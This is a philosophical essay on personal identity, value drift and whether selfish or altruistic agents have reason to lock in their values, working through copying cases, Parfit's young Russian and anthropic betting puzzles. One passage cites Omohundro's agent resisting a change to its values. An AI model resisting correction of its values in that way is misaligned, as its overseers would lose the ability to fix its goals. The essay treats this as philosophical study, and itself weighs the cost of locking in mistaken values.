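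On the bodily view, whether a later agent is you does not depend on its values. Bernard Williams supported this view in 1970 with a thought experiment. Someone tells you that you will be tortured tomorrow, then adds that you will lose your memories and character first. Most people would still be afraid, and the added news might frighten them more. If this fear is reasonable, a selfish person has reason to care about a successor who shares none of his values.

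On the psychological view, values are one of several links between earlier and later selves, and whether a later self is the same person can depend on how the links are counted. Suppose the pianist keeps nine-tenths of her tastes and ideals each year. Neighbouring years are then closely linked, forming an unbroken chain from twenty-five to fifty, but only 0.9²⁵, or about 7 per cent, of what she cared about at the start is left at the end. The gardener is the same person if identity requires only a chain, but may not be if it requires many direct links. If an operation made the whole change overnight, the chain of values would break as well, although she would end up caring about exactly the same things as after the gradual change.

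*Against Coercion* is stricter about artificial agents. It holds that such an agent needs a stable cluster of core characteristics to persist over time. These can change only slowly, if at all, while more superficial characteristics can change freely. Whether value drift threatens the agent then depends on which values belong to the core, and the agent or its designer may have to decide that.

### Whether identity is what matters

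Copying causes trouble for any theory that treats survival as identity. Sider (2018), in *Asymmetric personal identity*, sets out the usual version, in which surgeons divide one woman's brain and put the halves in two new bodies. If only one half had survived, she would surely have been the person who woke up with it. The survival of the other half can hardly have killed her, so she seems to be the same person as both. But the two women are different people, and two things identical to a third must be identical to each other.

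Parfit argued that the original woman ceases to exist, but that this is not bad for her in the way death is, because each of the later women preserves what was important to her. He concluded that identity is not what matters in survival, and that a person can have what matters twice over. The philosopher David Lewis wanted to maintain that identity is what matters. He held that two women had been there from the start, sharing a body and all their thoughts until the operation separated them.

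The egoist who compared himself to the traveller with two suitcases can use Lewis's account to defend the comparison. It seemed to fail because neither future man had a better claim than the other to be the man in the machine. If two men were lying there all along, each always had one future, and neither changed his values on seeing the colour of his walls. But this defence works only if there were already two men the evening before, and few people would accept that just to defend their selfishness.

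Zuboff (1990) imagines exchanging the parts of your body with those of your duplicate, a few at a time. No single step seems to make you change places, yet by the end you apparently have. He concludes that one person has both bodies and will experience waking up in each, though each awakening will wrongly seem to be the whole of his experience. He also thinks that the ordinary boundaries between people are an illusion, so on his view a selfish agent would have to care about everybody.

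These accounts differ on what the egoist should want the chooser in Dai's copying case to do. In the table, "the original" is the man who wakes in the old body, and each man is equally likely to be the chooser.

| Account | What the egoist wants the original to do | What he wants the duplicate to do | Whether a selfish chooser agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily continuity | Keep | Give | Only the original |
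| Parfit | Give | Give | No |
| Lewis | Give | Give | No |
| Zuboff | Give | Give | Yes |

On the bodily view, the egoist expects to wake as the original, so he cares only about that man. The arrangement in the first row is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5 to him, which is better than having both men give. If he knew the original would be the chooser, he would have no conflict with his later self and no reason to change himself. On Zuboff's view, the chooser who keeps the unit is mistaken about which pleasures are his. Dai's example gives an egoist a reason to rewrite his values for both copies only if something like Parfit's or Lewis's view is right.

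On Parfit's view, too, the chooser has no self-interested reason to give anything to the other copy just because they share a past. Each copy continues the mental life of the man as he was that evening, but neither continues the other's.

Several philosophers deny that so much follows from a theory of identity. Adams (1989) disputes the practical conclusions Parfit drew from his theory. Some Kantian critics grant the theory but say that people have good practical reasons to set it aside when they deliberate, for instance because a person has only one body and must choose one course of action. Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, argues that these replies fail. Even if they work in ordinary life, they help little with the case of the copied man, because his two successors have separate bodies and can act independently.

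### Whether losing one's values is like dying

Parfit describes a young Russian who will inherit large estates in several years. He has socialist ideals and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks her to, because he regards his ideals as essential to him and wants her to think that he no longer exists if he loses them.

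If he is right, a selfish agent has a new reason to lock its values. Omohundro's book-loving agent resists the arsonist because it would otherwise stop protecting books, a reason that depends on what the agent will be able to do. Suppose a guard plans to drug a prisoner to reverse his convictions, and the prisoner will never again affect anything outside his cell. His convictions will achieve nothing either way, but if they are part of what makes him who he is, he still has a selfish reason to refuse the drug.

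The comparison with death has limits, because someone still exists after the drift. Parfit (1973) argued that psychological connections come in degrees, and that a person may regard a weakly connected later self as distinct from himself. Suppose the pianist multiplies the value of the gardener's satisfaction by c, the degree to which she considers the gardener to be herself. On the earlier figures, the gardener's life is worth 100c to her and staying a pianist is worth 10. If c is 0.07, the post abroad is worth 7 and she should refuse it. If c is 0.2, it is worth 20 and she should take it, although most of what she cares about will be gone. This discount treats part of the later benefit as somebody else's, whereas Pettigrew's weights divide the decision among her selves.

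Anyone who regards value drift as a kind of death also gives up some claims on his successor. Parfit thought that weak connections between earlier and later selves make past commitments less binding. The Russian won't inherit his land for several years, and if he ceases to exist by losing his ideals before then, the land he is now giving away will belong to another man. An egoist might not care, but the Russian wants to keep a promise to the peasants out of his own property, and he can't easily call the land his if he thinks its owner will be someone else.

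If a later agent can be oneself without sharing one's values, a selfish agent has a selfish reason to look after a later self whose values it rejects. A pacifist who expects to become enthusiastic about war should still take care of his teeth for his later self's sake, even if he won't save for the rifle that self will want. Similarly, people who care about a relative with a gambling habit want him to be healthy and comfortable, but few of them pay for his bets. This kind of care includes providing what both selves consider good, but it leaves open how much to help with what only the later self values.

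Sider thinks that sameness of character does not count towards identity at all. If someone on a distant planet happens to share his traits, he says, that is no reason to identify the two of them. This shows that shared values are not enough to make someone me. Losing them could still matter to identity when memory and body stay the same, since shared values might strengthen those other links even if they count for nothing alone. Everyday practice gives mixed evidence, since people call a convert "a different person" but expect her to keep paying her mortgage.

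### When looking back and looking ahead disagree

Most theories assume that if the later gardener was the earlier pianist, then the pianist will be the gardener. Sider argues that this can fail. He imagines that Walter Mitty, the daydreamer in a James Thurber story, leads a dull suburban life by day and fights crime every night, as he has always dreamed of doing. At night he remembers his days, but by day he doesn't remember his nights or know that they happen.

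Sider applies two tests to Mitty, who is a suburban man by day and a crime-fighter by night. The first uses a kind of regret that someone can properly feel only for what he did himself. At night Mitty can feel this regret about what he did that afternoon, so by this test he was the suburban man. The second test concerns self-interest. If I will be a certain person, I have a reason to care what happens to him, and his successes are good news for me. But the daytime man would not be glad to learn of the night's adventures. He would think that some lucky person was living out his dream with his body, so by this test he will not be the crime-fighter.

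Sider explains the difference by the links each man has to the other. Memory gives a later self grounds to identify with an earlier one, but it gives the earlier self no grounds to identify with the later one. For that, people rely on anticipating an experience, forming intentions they expect to carry out, and seeing the future as part of their life story. Daytime Mitty can do none of this for his nights, even after he learns about them, because he keeps waking up with no memory of them.

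Sider's verdict on the daytime man depends on how one imagines the case. Sider believes that if the nights brought torture, the man would soon stop fearing them, since he would wake each day remembering no pain. Others may think he would only have got used to something terrible. A friend pointed out to Sider that if Mitty went out on a single night and died at dawn, the man who went out would clearly be Mitty. Sider accepts this and replies that repeated forgetting makes the difference. This implies that whether tonight's crime-fighter will be Mitty depends partly on what has happened on other nights, which is hard to accept. Sider expects his argument to persuade only people who already favour a psychological account.

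Ordinary lives contain a milder version of the asymmetry. At fifty, a woman usually includes her youth in her life story, but at twenty-five she has no such story about her fifties. The gardener can be embarrassed by how the young pianist treated a rival. The pianist can hardly look forward to pruning roses, has no plans to do it and would leave it out of any account of her life. So the gardener may have good reason to honour the pianist's debts, while the pianist has a weaker reason to save for the gardener. Sider leaves open how large such differences normally are, and asks whether they affect how irrational it is to smoke.

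To make sense of this without denying that identity is symmetrical, he treats a person at a given moment as a brief stage. "I will fight crime tonight" is true if some later stage is a counterpart of the present one, and a later stage can be an earlier one's counterpart without the reverse being true. A copied man has one counterpart in a red room and another in a blue room, so he can truly say that he will wake in the red room and that he will wake in the blue one. Sider finds this awkward, because someone who had been through the procedure many times would reasonably feel only 50 per cent sure of seeing red. He therefore proposes a special kind of first-person thought about the future, in which a man can be unsure what he will see even though he knows everything that will happen.

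### Doing without a personal future

Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Anthropic Trilemma*, derives an absurd result from this feeling of expectation. Suppose a man runs as a computer program, and the more copies of him will have an experience, the more strongly he should expect it. He buys a lottery ticket with a one in a billion chance of winning, and someone pauses his program before the draw. If he wins, the computer wakes a trillion copies of him for ten seconds to see the result, then merges them back into one. If he loses, it wakes him alone. Winning has a weight of 1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 1,000, against about 1 for losing. He should therefore be 99.9 per cent sure that he will see he has won, and once he has seen it, he should expect it to stay true after the merger.

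Yudkowsky considered accepting that people could steer their own futures like this. Nick Bostrom suggested to him that the man should expect to have won after five seconds but to have lost after fifteen. That breaks the ordinary rules for combining probabilities, since a man who has won at five seconds will still have won at fifteen. One could also deny that extra copies add any weight. But the problem might return if the copies differed slightly and later forgot their differences, and denying the weight causes other trouble in a universe large enough to contain a copy of everyone by chance. In quantum physics, splitting and merging leave the total weight unchanged, which would avoid the puzzle, but Yudkowsky saw no way to set up a similar rule for programs.

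The remaining option is to deny that anyone has a personal future. On this view, there will be an Eliezer Yudkowsky and a Britney Spears in five seconds, but it makes no sense to ask which of them the present Yudkowsky will become. Yudkowsky took this to imply that selfishness is incoherent. He was reluctant to believe it, and doubted that, if he were really selfish, he could jump off a cliff confident that somebody else would hit the ground.

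Even if no thread of experience connects the present Yudkowsky to any future person, his utility function can give a large weight to the man who will wake in his bed and a small one to Britney Spears. An agent with that function can rank outcomes and act consistently. It will stay away from a cliff because it cares about the man who would land. But it can no longer justify favouring this man by saying that it will be him. It also has no new reason to care about everyone equally, since without such a thread, no fact makes Britney Spears's future its own either.

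The loss matters most when people can't rely on habit. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post, who had worked on these questions since 1997, thought that anticipation is an evolved adaptation that will start to mislead people once they can copy themselves. He asked whether someone who faces torture in an hour should make many copies of himself who will be spared. Making nine copies would cut the average suffering among his successors by nine-tenths but leave the total unchanged, so whether it helps depends on which he cares about. UDT doesn't use anticipation, so the commenter concluded that a person would have to settle this question before adopting it.

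Armstrong thinks that people should work from preferences to identity instead of the other way round. An agent's concerns would then determine a useful notion of who it is, and agents with different concerns could have different notions. On this approach, the young Russian makes no mistake when he says he would cease to exist without his ideals, because he is stating where his self-concern ends. But concern can't be enough to determine identity. A mother who cares more about her daughter than about herself does not expect to become her daughter, and most people would also require memory or some bodily link.

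The choice also has limits. Armstrong notes that even a selfish agent must value some sufficiently close future version of itself, or it can't be said to make decisions at all. A thirsty man who reaches for a glass is acting for someone who will exist a few seconds later. A commenter on *Dissolving the thread of personal identity* called personal identity "somewhat conventional but not arbitrary", which seems about right for selfish agents. They have little choice about whether to count themselves a few seconds from now, but much more about whether to count copies, mergers and successors with new values.

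Being free to decide which later agent counts as himself also gives an egoist no easy way to avoid future suffering. Suppose he expects a toothache next month and considers declaring that the person who will have it is somebody else. He has to judge the declaration by what he cares about now, and he now cares about that person. The declaration wouldn't spare that person any pain, and it would make him less likely to see a dentist.

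## How the problem differs for altruistic values

An altruist would gain nothing by declaring that next month's toothache will be someone else's, because she cares about toothaches whoever has them. She also has less reason to change her mind when someone copies her or tells her which of several people she is, as the example of the ticket on sale in Room 1 shows.

### What altruists would pay for the ticket

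The machine creates one woman on heads and two on tails, and the woman in Room 1 can pay x dollars for a ticket worth $1 on heads. Suppose she is a utilitarian, who gives her own welfare no more weight than anyone else's. A total utilitarian judges outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, and an average utilitarian divides that sum by the number of people. Suppose too that nobody else exists and that the seller is a machine that destroys the money it takes. Armstrong makes a similar assumption about his bets, because a thorough altruist would otherwise count the seller's profit.

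On heads there is only one woman, so buying adds 1 − x to both the total and the average. On tails it takes x from the total but only x/2 from the average, because two women share the loss. At the coin's ordinary odds, buying is worth

average: ½(1 − x) + ½(−x/2) = ½ − ¾x, which is positive below ⅔

total: ½(1 − x) + ½(−x) = ½ − x, which is positive below ½.

Now the seller tells her that she is in Room 1. Neither utilitarian calculation depends on which room she is in, so neither changes. The average utilitarian will still pay up to ⅔ of a dollar and the total utilitarian up to ½, but the selfish woman's limit falls from ⅔ to ½. At a price of 60 cents, the selfish woman therefore plans to buy but refuses after hearing the news, while the average utilitarian still buys and the total utilitarian still refuses.

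An agent need not be kind for this to hold. Armstrong also describes an agent devoted to a single cause, such as making paperclips, raising shareholder value or awaiting the Messiah, who puts that cause above her own pleasure and everyone else's. If she would spend her winnings on the cause, she too pays up to ½ both times. She and her copy want the same thing, even when they state it without the word "I".

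An agent can get this benefit without being impartial towards everybody. One of Armstrong's characters would rather eat a chocolate bar herself than let Cinderella have it, but doesn't mind whether she or her own copy eats it. The egoist who locks in his values the evening before the copying becomes this kind of agent.

### When altruists are inconsistent too

The altruists' prices stay the same only because they put the chance of heads at ½ throughout. Suppose the total utilitarian reasons by self-sampling instead, so that learning she is in Room 1 raises the chance of heads to ⅔. Buying is then worth ⅔(1 − x) − ⅓x = ⅔ − x, so she will pay up to ⅔, though she had planned to pay at most ½. If the average utilitarian reasons the same way, her limit rises from ⅔ to ⅘, since buying is worth ⅔(1 − x) − ⅓(x/2) = ⅔ − ⅚x to her.

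Self-sampling removed the selfish woman's inconsistency but creates one for both altruists. The two women are identical and will make the same plan, so each can count on the other to follow it. If a selfish woman is in Room 2, the ticket bought by the woman in Room 1 costs her nothing. An altruist in Room 2 would mind the other woman's loss, so she counts that possible loss when she makes her plan. When she learns that she is in Room 1, she rules out being in Room 2 and stops counting the loss she would have minded there.

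A total utilitarian can avoid the problem by keeping the probability of heads at ½, and she can still learn from evidence. In Dai's example, 99 people in 100 hear the truth about a coin. Suppose everyone who hears "heads" buys a ticket that costs x dollars and pays $1 on heads. If the coin landed heads, 99 people gain 1 − x each, and if it landed tails, one person loses x. The policy is worth ½ × 99(1 − x) − ½x, which is positive at any price below 99 cents. The evidence affects her decision by changing how many people buy.

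Altruists still have to decide whom to count, and this can change what they pay. Armstrong shows with a similar bet that an average utilitarian's price depends on how many other people she includes. If n other people exist whom the coin doesn't affect, buying the Room 1 ticket raises the average by (1 − x)/(n + 1) on heads and lowers it by x/(n + 2) on tails. She breaks even at a price of

(n + 2) ÷ (2n + 3),

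which is ⅔ when n is 0, 0.6 when n is 1 and about 0.502 when n is 100. In a crowded world she would bet almost exactly like a total utilitarian. If she counts only the women whom the machine creates, she goes back to paying ⅔.

### My children, my generation, my world

Much of what people call altruism is concern for particular others, picked out with words such as "my" and "now". Suppose a mother cares only about her own daughter, and a machine copies them both. One of the two mothers will then choose between one treat for her own daughter and two for the other girl. Before the copying, the mother sees a ½ chance that her daughter will be the chooser's. She expects her daughter to get ½ × 1 = 0.5 treats if the chooser keeps the treat and ½ × 2 = 1 if the chooser gives, so she wants the chooser to give. But the chooser will keep the treat for her own daughter. The mother therefore has a reason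 to change her values beforehand, even though she wants nothing for herself.

If the machine copied only the mother, both women would care about the same girl and agree about her treats, though they might still quarrel over who should bring her up. Concern for one's own child therefore causes this inconsistency only when "my daughter" could come to refer to different girls, which could not happen with a utilitarian's "everyone".

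Concern for the present generation is also indexical, because "present" refers to a different time as years pass. KatjaGrace (2025), in *Winning the power to lose*, argued that people who disagree about slowing the development of AI are mostly on the same side, since they all want a good future. Matthew Barnett replied that they often disagree about values too. He gives most weight to people alive now or soon, and a delay might mean that some people die whom new medicine would have saved. Another commenter, Logan Riggs, calculated that, on this view, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of everyone's death by at least one percentage point, because about 1 per cent of the world's people die each year. Michael Dickens pointed out that this calculation leaves out everyone not yet born, and Riggs agreed.

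A donor who counts only the people alive when she makes her decision has a reason to bind her successors, even if they share her principle. Suppose she sets up a fund that trustees will spend in seventy years, either on care for people who are alive today and will by then be very old, which is worth 1 unit, or on schools for children born in the meantime, which is worth 2. She rates the care at 1 and the schools at 0, because the children don't exist yet. The trustees will count everyone alive in seventy years, so they will rate the care at 1 and the schools at 2. If she wants the old people to have the money, she has to write that into the deed.

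She could instead define her concern as "everyone alive in 2025" and never change it. She would then be consistent, but if she lived long enough, she would be surrounded by children whose welfare meant nothing to her. Few people who say they care about the present generation would want that.

"Actual" can work like "now", because people in any possible world would call their own world the actual one. Suppose a woman is completely impartial between people but cares only about the actual world. She runs a clinic that can treat one patient for every $100, and she meets Omega from the counterfactual mugging problem. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth ½ × (−1) + ½ × 100 = 49.5 patients to her, so she would bind herself to pay for her patients' sake. If she hasn't done so and the coin lands tails, she refuses, because paying would leave one patient untreated and help nobody in the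 actual world.

Dai, in *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies*, is puzzled that the woman would want to overrule her later self, which also cares only about the actual world and knows more about which world that is. DiGiovanni, who says that he too cares only about the real world for its own sake, answers with the case of the man stranded in the desert, who gains if the driver expects him to pay but loses by paying. This seems to solve the puzzle, because only the earlier self can still influence the prediction, however much more the later self knows.

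Dai also doubted that altruists have a compelling reason to care only about the real world. DiGiovanni replied that people usually defend caring about other possible worlds by appealing to consistency over time, which he sees no independent reason to accept. He can take that position, but on his view an altruist will sometimes want to bind her later self, just as an egoist does.

### The Russian and his selfish twin

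Altruistic values can also change in content. Parfit's young Russian, for example, has no doubt about who he is, but he signs away his future estates in case his socialist ideals fade.

*Parfit and the Russians* treats the case as an example of how Parfit's view of identity affects promises. Parfit suggests that if the Russian, in middle age, asks his wife to revoke the document, she may feel that he can't release her from her promise, because she made it to the young man.

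Suppose the Russian has a selfish twin who will inherit an estate of the same size. The twin loves horse racing and wants to spend it all on a stable, but he expects that in middle age horses will bore him and he will want to travel. He could sign a similar document that permanently commits the money to a stable.

| | If he signs and then changes | If he doesn't sign and then changes |
|---|---|---|
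| The idealist | The peasants get the land and his older self loses it | His older self keeps the land and the peasants go without |
| The selfish twin | His older self owns a stable that bores him | His older self travels |

The idealist wants the peasants to have the land even if he stops wanting this. If he doesn't sign, many families may be poorer for the rest of their lives, and they will mind this regardless of what he has come to think. Nobody will miss the horses if his twin doesn't sign. The twin presumably wants them only for as long as he enjoys them, so his desire is conditional on its own persistence, in Bricker's sense, and losing it frustrates no desire.

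The peasants would be worse off without the land, but it is harder to say whether the older man would wrong them by keeping it. He would if he had promised it to them, or if it was rightly theirs all along, as the young man believes. The older man may deny both. He also has a complaint, because his younger self, whose opinions he no longer shares, decided what happens to his fortune. But most people would accept the result if the young man had inherited early and given the land away. The peasants' gain also counts against the complaint. If the selfish twin binds his older self, the older self has the same complaint, but no one else gains anything that could count against it.

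The older twin might wrong his younger self by selling the horses. In an exchange with Dai, David Matolcsi imagined a child who vows to spend one hundred-millionth of his money on action figures if he grows up to be rich. Matolcsi thought that the adult would usually keep the vow. Dai asked why, and suggested that the adult might be morally uncertain and think he might owe something to his former self. For a billionaire, the vow costs $10. A man could easily spend that much in memory of his childhood and still refuse to spend his whole estate on horses he no longer likes.

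So an altruist who foresees a change in his ideals usually has a stronger reason to bind himself than an egoist who foresees a change in his tastes. This reason is weaker if many others share his aims. If a thousand landowners have signed similar documents and one revokes his, the peasants still get 999 estates.

### Locking in a moral mistake

The young Russian's ideals may be mistaken, however, and a document that protects them from temptation also prevents him from correcting them. A sincere philanthropist in 1750 might have thought slavery acceptable. If he had locked in his values, he might have left a fund whose trustees could never spend money on freeing slaves.

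In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai thinks people are still very far from knowing what rationality and morality consist of. He concludes that the most important thing for now is to preserve "normative option value", roughly the ability to act on better answers if someone finds them. Similarly, he no longer fully endorses his own theory, UDT, although he knows of no specific theory that seems better. He says that if his future self follows something like UDT, it will be because that self thinks it is right, not because he committed to it now.

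How much this counts against locking depends on why the altruist expects to change. Let q be the chance that a change in her values would be an improvement. Suppose that locking does G units of good if the change would have been for the worse, and L units of harm if it would have been for the better. She should lock her values if

(1 − q)G is more than qL.

The Russian expects wealth and comfort to weaken his ideals, but neither is a reason to think those ideals are wrong. If he puts q at 0.1, he should lock them unless L is more than nine times G. If he expected to change his mind after ten years of farming beside the peasants instead, he might put q at 0.8, and then he should lock them only if G is more than four times L. The weakness of this method is that he has to estimate q using his present moral judgement, which may itself be wrong, so a confident fanatic will put q near zero.

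The Russian could have reduced this risk, because his document already lets his wife revoke it. He could have asked her to revoke it if he gave her reasons she found convincing, and to refuse if he merely wanted the money. She might have judged badly, but she would at least not have been tempted to keep the estate, since she had never owned it.

Leaving values open is risky too. Discussing plans for an AI system to act on what some chosen people would want after ideal reflection, Dai asked how anyone could know that the reflection would not corrupt those people's values, or that their real values are highly altruistic. An altruist who stays open to argument may therefore end up caring less about other people. This could be because she discovered that she had exaggerated what she owes them or because clever reasoning led her astray, and she may not be able to tell which.

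### Being wrong about one's own good

An egoist can be wrong about what will please him, as the twin would be if the horses bored him within a month. It is less obvious whether he can make a mistake more like the philanthropist's. Parfit imagined a man who cares in the ordinary way about his whole future except Tuesdays. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over the slightest pain on Wednesday, although when Tuesday comes he minds pain as much as anyone. Most people would say that he is wrong about what is good for him, not just unusual in his tastes. If he locked in his values, he would keep choosing agony on Tuesdays to avoid slight pain on other days.

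Such a mistake is harder to find in the pianist's case. If her good is whatever she wants after careful thought, her present preference for performing can be wrong only if she hasn't thought carefully or has misunderstood what she wants. But if some lives are better for a person regardless of what she thinks of them, she can be as wrong about her own good as the philanthropist was about slavery. Philosophers disagree about which view is right, so a selfish agent who is unsure has a similar reason to hesitate before locking in her ideals.

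The philanthropist could have asked a slave what slavery was like, and the answer would have been evidence that he was wrong. The pianist can't ask the woman she will be at fifty when she is twenty-five. But the philanthropist's mistake harms people who had no say in it, whereas the pianist will suffer from her own mistake.

Selfishness may itself be the mistake, if it rests on a false belief that other people's experiences are less real than one's own. A reader of *Where do selfish values come from?* raised this possibility, comparing selfish people to a machine that makes paperclips because it can't examine a hidden belief that paperclips lead to more staples. The machine could be a paperclip maker or a mistaken staple maker, and its behaviour alone might not show which. If the reader is right, an egoist who locks in his selfishness makes the philanthropist's mistake on a larger scale,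 because he locks out concern for everyone else.

### Whether selfishness is as hard as altruism

Dai ended that post by suggesting that selfishness may raise as many difficult philosophical problems as altruism. The table lists the main questions for each.

| Altruism | Selfishness |
|---|---|
| Whose good counts, and whether that includes animals, machines and people not yet born | Which later agent counts as oneself |
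| How to add up the good of different people | How much one's good at each time counts |
| What makes a life go well for the person living it | By which standard one's own life goes well |

Altruists disagree widely about the first question. Barnett, who gives most weight to people alive now or soon, does not favour humans over AI systems in the distant future. He thinks that AI systems will very likely matter morally if they become complex agents that pursue long-term goals in the real world. The answers have large practical effects. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter on KatjaGrace's post, would accept a year's delay in AI development to reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.002 percentage points, if deaths during the delay were its only harm. By his figure, 0.7 per cent of people die each year, which is 350 times as large as that reduction. The trade makes sense only if he is trying to protect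 much more than the lives of people now alive.

The two columns overlap. An altruist who wants to help the pianist has to decide whether to support her present ambition or the satisfaction she would find in a garden. The pianist faces the same question about her own life, but the altruist faces it about everyone he wants to help. An egoist who can be copied also has to decide whether to add or average his copies' pleasures, which is otherwise a problem for altruists.

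Some altruists can ignore which later agent is the same person. A total utilitarian who counts only pleasure can add up every pleasant moment without asking who has it. But an altruist who wants to spread benefits fairly across whole lives needs to know where one life ends and another begins. By this count, altruism probably has more questions to settle than selfishness. Dai's comparison is more convincing as a reply to people who assume that selfish values are simple and only moral ones need explaining. Selfish values also have a difficulty that fully impartial ones lack, because merely learning which person she is can change a selfish agent's idea of whose good matters.

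Dai was no more confident about the comparison fourteen years later. Barnett had described himself as essentially a preference utilitarian, someone who wants to satisfy everyone's preferences. In a comment on KatjaGrace's post on 24 May 2025, Dai asked how this fits with decision theories that already recommend taking other agents' preferences into account because those agents may do the same in return. A preference utilitarian who follows such a theory may count some people's preferences twice. Dai thought utilitarians who count pleasure have a milder version of this problem.

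Suppose a utilitarian who values everyone's pleasure meets an egoist who values only his own. They can produce either 3 units of pleasure for the utilitarian or 2 for the egoist, and they agree to choose the option with the higher sum of their two utilities.

| Option | Utilitarian's utility | Egoist's utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units of pleasure for the utilitarian | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 units of pleasure for the egoist | 2 | 2 | 4 |

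They choose the second option, which produces less pleasure, because the egoist's 2 units count once in his own utility and again in the utilitarian's. They could bargain by some other rule, but any rule that gives weight to both utilities may favour the egoist in this way.

Dai noted that the double counting disappears if everyone has selfish values and cooperates because of their decision theory. Two egoists would compare 3 with 2 and choose the first option. But he added that selfish values have their own problems, and described his position as "high confusion and uncertainty". One problem is that if one of the two egoists were about to be copied, they would first have to agree whether he was bargaining for one person or two.
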